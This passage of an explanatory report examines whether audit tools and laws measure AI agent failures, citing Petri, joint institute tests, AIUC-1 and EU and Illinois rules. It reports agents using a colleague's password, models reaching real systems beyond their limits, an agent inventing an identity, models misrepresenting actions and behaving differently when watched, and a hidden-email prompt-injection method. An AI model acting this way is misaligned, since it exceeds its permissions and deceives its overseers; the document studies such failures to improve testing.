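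For example, a user might repeatedly ask a payment agent to send £100. If the agent always sends £110, the average squared error is 10² = 100, all of it from bias, because the variance is zero. If it sends £90 half the time and £110 the other half, the average squared error is again 100, but all of it comes from variance, because the average payment is correct. A stability test would catch the second error but miss the first.

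The researchers found that failures became less coherent the longer models spent reasoning and acting. If that holds for deployed agents, perturbation tests would catch more of their failures than the office example suggests. Not every agent failure is the result of a hidden plan, but the persistence in Anthropic's October report looks more like bias than variance, because the model keeps working towards its assigned task and gets around obstacles.

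### Where the older method still works

Agents read web pages, emails and documents, and an attacker can hide instructions in them, which is called prompt injection. An attacker might use a hidden line in an email to tell an agent to forward the latest invoice to a stranger, and the agent might obey as though its user had asked. The email is an adversarial input in the old sense, since an outsider deliberately altered it to make the system fail.

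The old procedure works well here. A tester gives an agent 500 ordinary emails to summarise, then gives it the same emails with the hidden line added. If the agent forwards no invoices the first time and 20 the second, the hidden line caused the difference, and the attack succeeded in 4% of cases. The tester can also search for more effective wording, much as the boundary attack searches for a smaller change to a photograph. In both cases, a failed search doesn't prove that a better search would also fail.

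The limit on the size of the change is harder to apply to agents. An attacker has little reason to keep the hidden text short if nobody will read it, just as the pirate with the boxing match had no reason to hide a border around the picture. The tester also has to check whether the agent forwarded the invoice, because its summary of the email might be perfect even if it did.

Even a perfect result wouldn't rule out the other failures. The office agent with the colleague's password had received no malicious instructions. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reviews Anthropic's system card for the two models. The card covers prompt injection in a chapter on agentic safety and gives its update on alignment risk elsewhere. An auditor could easily report evidence about prompt injection as evidence about alignment risk.

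Tests for backdoors, or hidden triggers, also work on agents, and they come closer to testing for misalignment. The tester runs the same task with and without a suspected trigger and compares the results. If the trigger is a date, for example, an agent might write safe code until a certain year and then add a security hole. Changing only the date in the test environment would expose this.

The same comparison of behaviour before and after a small change can help detect some kinds of deception, such as when an agent behaves well only if it believes someone is watching. An auditor could run 200 tasks with a notice that staff review all logs, then run the same 200 with a notice that logging is off. If the agent misuses passwords in 2 tasks in the first set and 14 in the second, the difference suggests that its behaviour depends on whether it believes it is being watched.

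But the auditor has to think of the trigger or find it by searching. The comparison shows no difference if an agent misbehaves with both notices, or if it misbehaves only under a condition the auditor hasn't tested. Backdoor tests catch only behaviour that depends on a condition the tester has varied, so they miss behaviour that is always there, as in the office example.

### What a test of agents must add

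The first addition is a record of the agent's actions, including every command, login, file access and form submission, with the time and the account used. The agent shouldn't be able to alter the record. Without it, the auditor of the office agent sees only 200 correct emails and has no reason to investigate.

The test also needs a clear rule for what the agent may do. Open Magazine's *CLAUDE FOUND THE INTERNET* notes that in the July incidents, the prompt didn't clearly specify which machines, domains or techniques were out of bounds, and the model treated whatever it could reach as part of the exercise. The list of forbidden actions in the Philadelphia case was clearer, but it didn't cover the police form. A rule that lists what the agent may do, and counts everything else as unauthorised, would have covered the form even if no one had anticipated it.

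Such a rule will also flag harmless actions that nobody thought to permit. For example, a strict rule might flag an agent for opening a public weather page while planning a trip. The auditor then has to review the flagged actions by hand or widen the rule, and must justify each change to the rule with a reason that a second auditor could check.

Finally, the agent needs an opportunity and a reason to break the rule. Willison (2026) quotes Anthropic as saying that six of the 141,006 cybersecurity runs it first reviewed, or about one in 23,500, involved unauthorised access to real systems. In the weakened sandbox, Mythos 5 went outside the limits in 39% of scenarios. The two rates come from different tasks and a different mix of models, so they don't measure the effect of the setting precisely. But in 2,000 runs, an auditor would probably see no cases at the first rate and would see hundreds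 at the second.

The test environment must also be cut off from the internet more reliably than the one in July. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reports that a misunderstanding between Anthropic and a testing partner had left that environment connected. A test for unauthorised logins should use a decoy server that the tester owns.

In the office example, suppose the agent ran into a locked file in only 50 of the 200 requests and misused the password in 6 of those. The misuse rate is 3% overall, but 12% among the requests that gave the agent a reason to misuse the password. An auditor who instead used 200 requests with locked files would expect about 24 cases of misuse, enough to see whether some kinds of file or password make it more likely. The auditor could then reword those requests to test whether the 12% depends on how the user asks.

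## Do newer tests for language models and agents fill the gap?

Newer tests fill the gap only partly. Researchers have built tests that examine what an agent does during a task, and AI laboratories and government institutes use them, but the kits and certificates available to compliance auditors deal mainly with inaccurate output and outside attack. A count of nearly 200,000 benchmark questions offers some evidence of a gap, but it is easy to overinterpret.

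### What 194,955 benchmark questions cover

*Bench-2-CoP* (Prandi, Suriani and colleagues, 2025) sorts 194,955 questions from six benchmarks by the risks they test, using categories from the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models. The categories include 13 capabilities, such as using tools and evading human oversight, and 9 propensities, such as discriminatory bias and hallucination (stating false or unsupported things as fact).

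The researchers found five of the six benchmarks in the public documents of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft and Google. They left out tests of coding and mathematics, which they considered less relevant to safety. The sixth, Humanity's Last Exam, is a newer set of 2,500 expert-written questions. They added it to see whether newer benchmarks match the regulation better.

The researchers first labelled 597 questions themselves and compared three language models' labels with their own. Gemini 2.5 Flash came closest, and it then labelled the whole collection. Its Cohen's kappa was 0.75 for capabilities and 0.82 for propensities, where 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement.

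On average, 61.6% of a benchmark's questions concerned hallucination and 31.2% concerned unreliable performance, but these shares vary widely between benchmarks when calculated from the paper's counts.

| Benchmark | Questions | Hallucination | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | 790 | 93.4% | 7.3% |
| CommonsenseQA | 10,962 | 83.0% | 6.9% |
| MMLU | 115,700 | 76.6% | 24.0% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 2,500 | 74.1% | 74.2% |
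| BIG-Bench Hard | 6,511 | 35.8% | 73.3% |
| BBQ | 58,492 | 6.9% | 1.4% |
| Average of the six | | 61.6% | 31.2% |

The averages give every benchmark equal weight, so TruthfulQA's 790 questions count as much as MMLU's 115,700. Pooling all the questions would give 54.7% for hallucination and 18.5% for reliability. The paper's abstract describes the averages as shares of "regulatory-relevant" questions, but the figures are correct only as shares of all the questions in each benchmark. The shares can add up to more than 100% because one question can count in several categories.

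No question in the collection concerned self-replication, autonomous AI development, evading human oversight, or collusion or conflict between AI systems. Five questions concerned autonomy.

Some of the higher counts also overstate how well the tests cover those risks. The MMLU count treats a wrong answer to a factual exam question as a hallucination, although the model may not know the answer. MMLU also supplied 808 of the 824 questions on misalignment. Prandi and colleagues found that these mostly test knowledge of ethical theories, so a model could answer them all correctly and still misbehave, for example by logging in with someone else's password.

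The labels for Humanity's Last Exam look doubtful for another reason. Gemini put 1,852 of its questions under hallucination and the same number under a tendency to use capabilities harmfully, so it may have attached both labels to the same questions. Three-quarters of a test of expert knowledge seem unlikely to measure a tendency to cause harm. The 12.35% average for harmful use comes entirely from this benchmark.

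### What the zeros show

All six benchmarks consist of questions and answers. A model taking them has no log to delete and no server to copy itself to, so it can't evade oversight or replicate itself during the test. The absence of these behaviors from the six benchmarks doesn't show that other kinds of tests omit them too.

The zeros are probably correct for these six sets, because exam questions on law and physics are unlikely to include hidden tests of self-replication. The validation sample can't confirm this directly, since its 597 questions would contain few or no examples of the rarest categories.

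Prandi and colleagues write that "we lack any standardized method to detect" such capabilities, but this broad claim doesn't follow from a study of six question sets. They chose the sets partly because companies publish scores on them, and they acknowledge that companies also commission specialised evaluations, often confidential, from groups such as METR. They are right about the narrower point that public benchmarks of this kind can't, on their own, provide the evidence needed for a full assessment of systemic risk.

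Tests of agents already existed when the paper appeared in August 2025. A month earlier, the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise of the International Network* (2025) announced that national institutes were testing agents together. Several of the exercise's task sets came from public agent benchmarks, including AgentDojo, AgentHarm and ToolEmu.

Prandi and colleagues also found that none of the six benchmarks systematically tests robustness to small changes in the input. The benchmarks omit perturbation tests as well as the failures of agents, so perturbation tests can't be the reason that agent failures are missing.

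### Singapore's kits for generative AI

Singapore has probably done more than most governments to give auditors tests they can run on a chatbot. It now has several tools for generative AI alongside its older toolkit for classifiers, which includes the blur test and the boundary attack.

One newer test, the AI Verify Foundation's *AI Verify Testing Framework*, is a checklist. It has covered generative AI since May 2025, and its intended users include external auditors. A company completes process checks under 11 principles, such as transparency, security and human oversight, and supports its answers with documents. The checks produce a summary of how the company manages its system. An auditor could complete the checklist without giving an agent any tasks, although the framework calls for technical tests where they apply.

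Between February and May 2025, the AI Verify Foundation and its parent, Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), ran the Global AI Assurance Pilot, which matched 17 organisations that had deployed generative AI with 16 specialist testing firms. The pilot required an outside organisation to test the complete application, according to the foundation's *Assurance Pilot Main Report* (2025).

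Each deployer chose the risks that mattered most to it. A hospital that wants to summarise medical reports, for example, has good reason to worry first about wrong summaries. Deployers chose inaccuracy for 15 of the 17 applications, breaches of sector rules and unsafe content for nine each, and security and inappropriate disclosure of data for three each. Unauthorised action wasn't among the eight categories, which is unsurprising given that only three of the applications used a language model to direct an agent.

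The testers rarely used off-the-shelf benchmarks, except for content safety. They preferred data made for the application, simulated edge cases and red-teaming, in which testers try to provoke failures. Perturbation tests did reappear. The testing firm Resaro introduced errors, including numerical and logical ones, into 100 ordinary queries to an anti-money-laundering assistant. Another firm, Vulcan, tried to make a manufacturer's internal chatbot reveal confidential designs and its own instructions. Resaro's test concerns unreliable output, while Vulcan's concerns attacks by outsiders or dishonest employees.

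The foundation and IMDA did not ask for the results, so the pilot is evidence of what testers measured and how, but not of how well the applications performed. One of its recommendations was to test intermediate steps as well as final outputs, which the AI Verify Foundation considered necessary for agents.

IMDA's *Starter Kit for Testing LLM-Based Applications for Safety and Reliability* (2026) turned these lessons into voluntary guidelines. It covers five risks:

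- hallucination and inaccuracy
- bias in decisions
- undesirable content
- data leakage
- vulnerability to adversarial prompts

For each risk, the tester first treats the application as a black box and scores its outputs, then examines components such as input filters. Moonshot, the foundation's open-source software, runs many of the tests and can use a second language model as the judge. Testers again use perturbation tests. They change an attribute such as an applicant's sex to see whether the decision changes, which would suggest bias, and they add spelling mistakes or reword the prompt to look for general weakness.

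The guidance on sample size suits common failures better than rare ones. IMDA suggests at least 30 to 50 prompts for a narrow topic and 100 to 200 for a wider one. If an agent breaks into a real system once in 23,500 runs, roughly the rate in Anthropic's first review of its cybersecurity exercises, a test with 200 prompts has less than a 1% chance of exposing the failure.

A footnote in the kit also understates the number of prompts needed to detect a 0.01% failure rate with 99.99% confidence, putting it at roughly 10,000. Testing 10,000 prompts gives a 63% chance of seeing at least one failure (1 − 0.9999^10,000), and 99.99% confidence takes about 92,000.

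The kit mentions checking an agent's tool calls before they run, but IMDA left methods for testing agents to future work. When Singapore published its governance framework for agents in January 2026, MDDI's *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* noted that IMDA was developing guidelines for testing agents.

Some testers have gone ahead without those guidelines. The pilot became a standing programme, the Global AI Assurance Sandbox. GovInsider's *Singapore to certify private sector AI testing firms* reports 30 applications from 14 sectors, some of them agents. The AI Verify Foundation's programme overview still lists hallucination, undesirable content, data disclosure and adversarial prompts as the main risks, and includes a lack of human oversight among the points specific to each use. The list is open-ended, so testers may include unauthorised logins, but they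 have to think of that risk themselves.

### AIUC-1, a certificate for agents

AIUC-1 is a standard written specifically for agents, and companies can be certified against it. arc42's *AIUC-1*, an entry on a software quality website, notes that the standard is the commercial initiative of one small company, AIUC. The standard's six principles are data and privacy, security, safety, reliability, accountability and society. ElevenLabs, a voice AI company that holds the certificate, counts 51 requirements and describes thousands of adversarial simulations.

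The procedure combines tests with an audit of the organisation. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, describes the later steps. AIUC helps the company close any gaps in its policies and technical controls. It then tests the system for risks including hallucinations, prompt injections, data leakage, unsafe tool calls and harmful outputs. Finally, an auditor examines the evidence and decides whether the company conforms to the standard.

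Different organisations do different parts of this work. The audit firm Schellman acts only as an independent assessor and doesn't advise its clients. *AIUC Agentic AI Certification* explains that BSI, the British standards body, audits governance, policies and operational controls. The company that wrote the standard and helped the client prepare also provides the technical tests. A buyer may want to know about this overlap, though it doesn't make the results wrong.

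AIUC-1 comes closest to the failures in the previous section in its testing for unsafe tool calls. A tool call is a request from the model to do something, such as send an email or run a command, so this testing covers actions as well as answers. The accountability principle also covers logs, which would help an auditor find an unauthorised login afterwards.

But the Cloud Security Alliance describes the tests as "adversarial threat scenarios", which suggests that most of them involve someone trying to make the agent misbehave. No attacker was involved when the office agent used a colleague's password. A tester would catch that behavior only if a scenario included a locked file and a password the agent could get. The standard's safety principle covers unintended harmful actions, so a tester would have grounds to include such a scenario.

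A newer accreditation for security testers also covers agents. IT Brief Australia reports that CREST, which accredits penetration-testing firms, expects its AI testers to examine a system's memory, tools and the software that coordinates them, as well as the model. Testing this broad can reveal an agent's actions, but its purpose is still to find out what an intruder could do.

### Inspect and Petri

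The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has made its evaluation software, Inspect, available to evaluators elsewhere (ITU, *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025*, 2025). A test in Inspect has a dataset of tasks, a procedure for running the model on them, and a scorer. The procedure can be a single question or an agent working with tools in a sealed environment.

Inspect therefore doesn't favour any particular risk. An evaluator could use it to run MMLU, a prompt-injection test or the office example with the locked files, and the scorer could check the final email or every login. Readers can't tell what an auditor measured just because the audit report names Inspect.

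Petri, which Anthropic released as open-source software in October 2025, is more specific. The person running the test describes a situation in a short instruction, written in ordinary language. One language model, the auditor, acts out the situation with the model under test over many turns, playing the user and inventing the results of any tools the model uses. Another model, the judge, reads the transcript and scores it for behaviours such as deceiving the user or taking drastic action that nobody requested.

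In the first trial, Anthropic used 111 such instructions on 14 leading models and elicited behaviours including deception, subversion of oversight and cooperation with human misuse. Subverting oversight is close to one of the categories that had no questions in *Bench-2-CoP*, which came out two months earlier.

Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) added 70 instructions, including some on collusion between agents. For each model tested, two auditor models ran all 181 instructions, producing 362 transcripts. Three judge models scored each transcript from 0 to 1 on every behaviour. The results showed differences between models. Grok 4, for instance, was more likely than the others to take an action on its own initiative and then misrepresent it when questioned.

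Petri tests for a model's own aims and habits, and for whether the model helps a malicious user. Its scores have no natural pass mark. Anthropic explains that they are meaningful mainly for comparing models, because the average depends on how many of the instructions could provoke the behaviour being scored. If an auditor doubled the number of instructions that give no opportunity to deceive, the average deception score would fall even though the model had not changed.

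Models may also recognise the test. Anthropic rewrote its instructions and added a classifier that rejects implausible moves by the auditor model. These changes cut how often Claude models voiced this recognition by a median of 47.3%, so a model that had voiced it in 20% of transcripts would do so in about 10.5%. But the more realistic tests hid opportunities for misbehaviour so well that some models missed them. A lower score for drastic action could then simply mean that the model hadn't noticed the opportunity.

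Version 3.0 of Petri can run a model with the instructions and surrounding software of a real product, which makes it more useful for auditing a deployed agent. Anthropic has used Petri on every Claude model since Claude Sonnet 4.5, and the AISI made it a major part of its tests for whether models sabotage AI research. Anthropic has since handed Petri's development to Meridian Labs, a non-profit, partly so that outsiders will regard the results as neutral.

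### Joint tests by national institutes

Government institutes have also worked together to test agents. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes an exercise that involved eight countries and the European Commission. Singapore led one strand, on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and the British institute led the other, on cybersecurity.

Singapore's strand tested two unnamed models on 156 tasks in each of nine languages, with simulated tools. In the first of three groups of tasks, the user asked for something harmful, such as finding a fake passport. In the second, the user's request was innocent, but a file or web page contained a malicious instruction. In the third, there was no attacker. For example, the agent might have to post tweets from a file, one of which contained a password. A safe agent would leave that tweet out or ask the user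 about it.

People and two judge models scored the whole record of each task, including the agent's reasoning and tool calls. The larger of the two tested models passed about 46% of tasks on average, and the smaller passed about 23%.

The agents did not necessarily behave dangerously in the other 54% and 77%. When the user's request was innocent, refusing it counted as a failure. In the third group, being unable to use the tools also counted. Execution failures occurred in about 30% of the innocent tasks in English. The pass rate therefore reflects both safety and competence, and an agent could raise it by learning to use the tools properly.

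The exercise was meant more to improve testing methods than to rank models, and the problems it found are useful to auditors. With 156 tasks and a single run, chance can move a pass rate near 46% by about eight percentage points either way. Depending on the language, one of the two judge models disagreed with human scorers on 15% to 36% of tasks, and the other on 23% to 41%. The judge models were usually more lenient than the human scorers. In one case, people correctly flagged a request to move money from stolen accounts as malicious, while the judge models classified it as a harmless transfer.

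Agents could sometimes tell from the simulation that they were being tested. One agent made up an identity, used it to apply for a US Social Security number, and added that users should treat such simulations "responsibly and ethically". Partly for this reason, Seah and colleagues recommend tools that imitate real software more closely.

The institutes adapted some of the tasks from older chatbot tests by turning questions such as "how can I do this" into instructions such as "do this for me" and giving the agents tools to carry them out. A question about fraud, for example, became a test of whether an agent commits fraud. An existing toolkit can evidently shape a new test without preventing it. The third group of tasks came closest to testing for unauthorised action, but it tested whether agents were careless with information more than whether they pursued a persistent aim.

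| Tool | Main users | What is run | What is scored | What it tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Verify framework for generative AI | Companies and auditors | Process checks | Documents on 11 principles | How the company manages its system |
| Starter Kit and Moonshot | Companies and outside testers | Prompts, red-teaming and component tests | Mainly outputs | Unreliable output; outside attack |
| Assurance pilot and Sandbox | Companies and outside testers | Tests made for each application | Outputs and some intermediate steps | Mainly unreliable output; some outside attack |
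| AIUC-1 | Certifiers | Adversarial simulations and an audit of controls | Outputs, tool calls and company records | Outside attack; unreliable output; own actions in part |
| Inspect | Institutes, laboratories and researchers | Any task the evaluator supplies | Whatever the scorer specifies | Any of the three |
| Petri | Laboratories, institutes and researchers | Simulated conversations and tool use | Behaviour in the transcript | The system's own aims and habits; help with misuse |
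| Joint testing, fraud and leaks | National institutes | Tasks with simulated tools | The full record of actions | Misuse; outside attack; careless handling of data |

### Invention or adoption?

Auditors could now fill most of the gap for unauthorised action by adopting the newer tests. They can already download software that runs an agent in a sealed environment and records each step, and the joint exercise shows one way to score the record. With Petri, an auditor could start testing the office agent by writing a paragraph of instructions about a locked file and a colleague's old email.

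Official guidance is further behind than the software. In July 2026, the network of institutes completed its first best-practice document, NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), which advises outside evaluators on choosing benchmarks and comparing results. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) describes "agentic capabilities" as a particular focus of the network's future work, so auditors may have to wait some time for an official method for testing agents.

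Slow adoption can also be reasonable. Fourteen of the 17 applications in Singapore's pilot didn't use a model to direct an agent, so their owners would have learned little from a sabotage test. The argument is much weaker for a company whose agent has a login, a payment account and access to customer records.

Researchers still have to invent some of the methods for measuring deception and unwanted goals. Petri can show that a model deceived a user in a particular transcript, which an auditor can use as evidence. It can't yet measure how often a deployed agent deceives people, because the result depends on the chosen situations, the judge's mistakes and whether the model recognised the test. Better software may reduce these problems, but an auditor who got a deception score of 0.04 from Petri would still need a criterion for how much deception is acceptable, and none of Singapore's kits supplies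 one.

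## Are the tools the cause, or do law, scope and cost decide what is measured?

Law and scope probably explain more of the gap than the tools do. Tools seem to matter most once a law has named a risk and somebody has to quantify it. The evidence is thin, partly because the EU's duties for high-risk AI systems don't apply yet and the first American law to require annual audits of frontier developers won't produce any until 2028.

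### How tools could decide what auditors measure

The argument that tools are to blame rests on a feedback loop. Auditors start by measuring what their software can calculate, and that becomes the usual metric. Officials who write guidance look for established methods, so they recommend that metric or name the software. Companies then need the software to follow the guidance, which gives its developers a reason to maintain it and new auditors a reason to learn it. The failures of agents can therefore go unmeasured without anyone deciding that they are unimportant.

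*Measurement and Fairness* (Jacobs and Wallach, 2019) distinguishes a construct, a property that nobody can observe directly, from its operationalisation, the observable quantity that stands in for it. In one example, American health services use software to choose patients for extra care. The construct is how much care a patient needs, but many of these programs instead predict how much the patient's care will cost, which is a simpler task. People with poor access to care cost less, however ill they are. Researchers who examined one program found that only 18% of the patients it picked were Black, and that Black and white patients with similar predicted costs differed in health.

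Jacobs and Wallach warn that people can mistake a measurement for the property it is meant to represent, as when a manager takes a robust accuracy score to mean that a system is safe.

Jacobs and Wallach also separate reliability from construct validity. A measure is reliable if it gives the same result at different times when the property hasn't changed. One New York teacher scored 6 out of 100 one year and 96 the next on a model meant to measure teachers' effectiveness, so the model was probably unreliable. Construct validity is a matter of degree, and they divide it into seven aspects. The office agent's behaviour matched in all 2,000 reworded runs, although it misused a colleague's password in 60 of them. Its stability score is perfectly reliable, but it does badly on most of the seven aspects as a measure of whether the agent respects its permissions.

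| Aspect | Question | The agent's stability score |
|---|---|---|
| Face validity | Do the results look plausible? | Yes, to an auditor who sees only correct emails |
| Content validity | Does the measure cover the whole property and nothing else? | No, it ignores logins |
| Convergent validity | Does it agree with sound measures of the same property? | No, a count of logins shows 3% misuse |
| Discriminant validity | Does it avoid picking up some other property? | No, it picks up consistency |
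| Predictive validity | Does it predict related facts that aren't part of the measure? | Probably not, for example colleagues' reports of strange logins |
| Hypothesis validity | Does it support what people have good reason to believe about the property? | Probably not; locked files should lead to more misuse, but the score needn't change |
| Consequential validity | What happens when people rely on it? | A company may give the agent access to more accounts |

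Agreement between measures can also mislead. Jacobs and Wallach point out that two models of reoffending would probably agree if both treated arrests as a record of crimes, and their agreement would hide the error they share. An auditor who runs ten attacks from one library could make the same mistake. Similar scores from all ten would give the auditor better evidence about altered inputs but none about passwords.

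Newer tools need the same scrutiny. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) applies Jacobs and Wallach's framework to language models that judge other models' output, such as Petri's judges. A deception score from such a judge sounds more relevant than a blur score, but someone still has to show that it measures deception.

In *Seeing Like a Toolkit*, Wong, Madaio and Merrill (2022) studied 27 AI ethics toolkits, including Fairlearn and AI Fairness 360, to see how toolkits influence what their users notice. Several describe fairness as both a social and a technical problem, but most mainly support technical work by developers and data scientists. One toolkit labels a model fair if all the metrics the toolkit calculates come out fair.

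Wong and colleagues warn that practitioners may not see problems outside a toolkit's scope as legitimate ethical issues. They compare this with industrial safety research, which found that organisations often ignore slow oil leaks because the leaks don't fit their categories. An agent that quietly logs in as a colleague and then sends the right file could go unnoticed for a similar reason.

Wong and colleagues read the toolkits and their documentation but didn't watch anyone use them. They had to estimate which toolkits people used from signs such as search rankings, practitioners' lists and activity around the code. Their study makes the mechanism plausible but doesn't show that any auditor missed a risk because of a toolkit.

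Audit-AI, one of the 27 toolkits Wong and colleagues studied, is also a counterexample. It looks for discrimination in a model's predictions, and it takes its metrics and its threshold for statistical significance from American employment rules, so in this case the law shaped the tool. Wong and colleagues note that Audit-AI doesn't address whether this definition of fairness applies outside American employment, which is also a problem with the four-fifths rule.

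The weakest link in the circle is from guidance to demand. Spain's guides to the AI Act name ART and Foolbox, but the download figures don't show whether the guides have led more auditors to use either library. The link could become much stronger when the EU publishes its technical standards. Data Protection Report (2026), a legal blog, notes that these standards will create a presumption of conformity, so a provider who preferred another test would have to defend the choice.

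### The case for scope, access and cost

Perhaps most compliance audits leave out the failures of agents because the systems they cover aren't agents. Much of the EU's high-risk list covers software that sorts or scores people, such as systems that rank job applicants, mark exams or match faces. When a border gate that compares travellers with their passport photographs fails, the likely causes are poor light, an old photograph or someone in a mask. Corruption tests and adversarial attacks cover much of this, and the auditor doesn't need to test the gate for deceptive behaviour.

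EU legislators describe the risks in much the same way. According to *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus, the requirements for high-risk systems address risks including bias, unpredictable behaviour, poor robustness or accuracy, attacks by third parties and lack of transparency. An unauthorised login could count as unpredictable behaviour, but that category is an awkward fit for an agent that misuses a password the same way every time.

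The duty also depends heavily on what the provider says a system is for. AI in a product can be high-risk if it is a safety component, and the Omnibus narrowed the definition of that term. A component has a safety function only if the provider intends it to prevent or reduce risks to people's health and safety or to property. Systems meant solely for convenience, automation or efficiency don't have one. A scheduling agent in a chemical plant would therefore have no safety function, but it would still count as a safety component if its failure could endanger people.

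The office agent that emails sales figures to colleagues probably isn't high-risk, because that use isn't on the list. Its provider would have no duty to assess it under these rules, and a better toolkit wouldn't change that. The agent's intended purpose is enough to explain the missing audit.

Lack of access can also leave a risk unmeasured, even if the law applies and the tool exists. For example, a developer may refuse to hand over an agent's logs.

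Cost is probably the most underrated of these explanations. Suppose a task takes an agent 30 minutes and a person needs 15 minutes to read the transcript. A test with 200 tasks takes 100 hours of running time, which parallel machines can shorten, and 50 hours of reading. An auditor may have time for that. But if the agent misuses a password in one run in 1,000, the auditor needs about 3,000 runs for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. Those runs would take 1,500 hours, and reading the transcripts would take another 750, which is more than four months of full-time work for one person. A judge model could do most of the reading, but such models' judgments often differed from people's in the joint exercise by national institutes.

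Tests of agents are also harder to repeat. A website that an agent used in March may have changed by April, whereas a set of labelled photographs will be the same next year. Auditors can avoid this by building a simulated website, but they have to pay for it and keep it realistic enough that the model doesn't recognise it as a test.

Cost depends partly on tools, because good software makes a test cheaper. If someone released a free simulated office with locked files, decoy passwords and a reliable judge, an auditor who had found such a test too expensive might then run it. That outcome could support both the tools explanation and the cost explanation.

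### What the rules ask for

The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) comes closest to requiring tests for misalignment. In a statement that the Future of Life Institute has posted, the chairs who led the drafting of its safety chapter call the Code a voluntary tool for complying with the AI Act. That chapter is for developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* (2025) defines as those trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, notes that these developers must always assess four risks:

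- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats
- loss of control
- cyber offence
- harmful manipulation

The Code defines loss of control as "humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". The possible sources of systemic risk it lists include misalignment with human intent, harmful resistance to changes in the model's goals, collusion with other AI systems, and "lawlessness", which means acting without reasonable regard for the legal duties a person would have in the same position. The January password incident fits the description of lawlessness quite well.

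A developer that signs must use state-of-the-art evaluations, including open-ended testing for unexpected behaviour, and techniques that reduce the risk of the model deceiving its testers. It must send the EU's AI Office a report that justifies its decision to release the model and contains all the relevant results, with at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. The report must also include any available reports from independent evaluators, as far as confidentiality allows.

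The developer still decides how much risk is acceptable. For each of the four risks, it must define measurable tiers based on the model's capabilities. It may also include the model's propensities, but it doesn't have to. A developer could therefore define its tiers for loss of control by the length of the tasks a model can finish alone, without setting a limit on how often the model evades oversight. The AI Office could object, because the Code is meant to be interpreted in light of its purpose. Even so, requiring tiers to be measurable favours whatever developers can already measure. Jacobs and Wallach describe the same mechanism, which here is part of the legal text.

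Under the Code, benchmarks also affect whether a developer must give outside evaluators free access for monitoring after release. The developer can avoid this if the model counts as "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier one. One condition is that the new model scores no higher, within a negligible margin, on lightweight benchmarks for the risk in question. The developer must also know of no differences, including in propensities, that would materially increase the risk. A developer that hasn't tested for a propensity may well not know of any difference in it, and so could meet this condition.

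The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) requires developers to hire an independent auditor every year if they train models with more than 10²⁶ calculations and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. The requirement starts on 1 January 2028, or 90 days after a developer first qualifies if that is later. The developer and auditor may not have a financial interest in each other, and the fee can't depend on the audit's result.

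The Act covers catastrophic risks, meaning a single incident that contributes to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to over $1 billion in damage. The incident must involve a model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user. Separately, developers must report when a model deceives them to get around controls or monitoring, if this happens outside a test meant to provoke it and shows materially increased catastrophic risk. A harmless login with a stolen password would fall well short of these thresholds.

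The auditor reports whether the developer has substantially complied with the Act's section on safety frameworks, describes any material deviations and assesses internal controls. The law firm Cooley says such audits verify that measures against risk work. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026) calls the audit relatively modest, since it checks a developer against its own published framework and doesn't evaluate the model's capabilities or whether its safeguards are adequate. The Act's text supports the narrower reading, because the developer chooses its own thresholds, assessments and safeguards.

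This makes the framework's wording very important. An auditor can check the records if a developer promises to run 1,000 office tasks before each release and to delay the release if the agent misuses a password in more than five of them, but if the developer only promises to "consider misalignment where appropriate", the auditor can confirm little more than that someone considered it. NYU Stern points out that several laboratories publish commitments too vague to audit.

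The penalties may encourage vagueness. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's briefing *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, a developer can face a civil penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, including for failing to follow its own framework. A developer that promises the 1,000 tasks in its framework and runs only 900 has failed to follow it, which it could have avoided by not giving a number.

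The third regime is the EU's rules for high-risk systems. The Digital Omnibus delayed their start from 2 August 2026 to the dates in the table below. The exemption for systems already on sale also covers further units of the same model, unless the design changes significantly.

| Rules | Risks named | What the reviewer checks | What the developer decides | Start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU high-risk rules | Mainly bias, poor accuracy or robustness, outside attack and lack of transparency | Usually the provider checks its own documents against the requirements | Intended purpose and most tests and metrics | 2 December 2027 for the eight sensitive areas; 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products |
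| EU Code of Practice | Four systemic risks, including loss of control | The AI Office receives the developer's reasons, results and samples | Whether to sign, and how much risk is acceptable | Published July 2025 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Catastrophic harm, including from a model that evades control | An independent auditor checks compliance with the framework rules | Thresholds, tests and safeguards | Audits from 1 January 2028 |

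### What each explanation predicts

If tools are the cause, measurement should change when a new tool appears, even if the law stays the same. Petri is the best example. The British institute made it a major part of its sabotage tests, though no law required this. But Anthropic built Petri to look for behaviour it already wanted to measure, and it had tested Claude Opus 4 for blackmail months earlier without it.

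Compliance kits haven't responded in the same way. Public agent tests such as AgentDojo were available by mid-2025, yet Singapore's 2026 starter kit left methods for testing agents to future work. If the available software alone determined what auditors measure, a kit would probably have included these tests by then. However, official kits take time to write, so the tools' effect may only be delayed.

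If law decides what is measured, measurement should change when a legal duty appears, even before good tools exist. New York City's hiring law is a poor test of this, though it seems to fit, because the ratio it prescribed was already decades old.

Loss of control is a better test because it entered the law before anyone had agreed how to measure it. When Apollo Research introduced its *Loss of Control Playbook*, it noted that the term appeared in the Code, in Californian law and in some companies' safety policies and system cards, but that policymakers still lacked a shared understanding of what it meant in practice.

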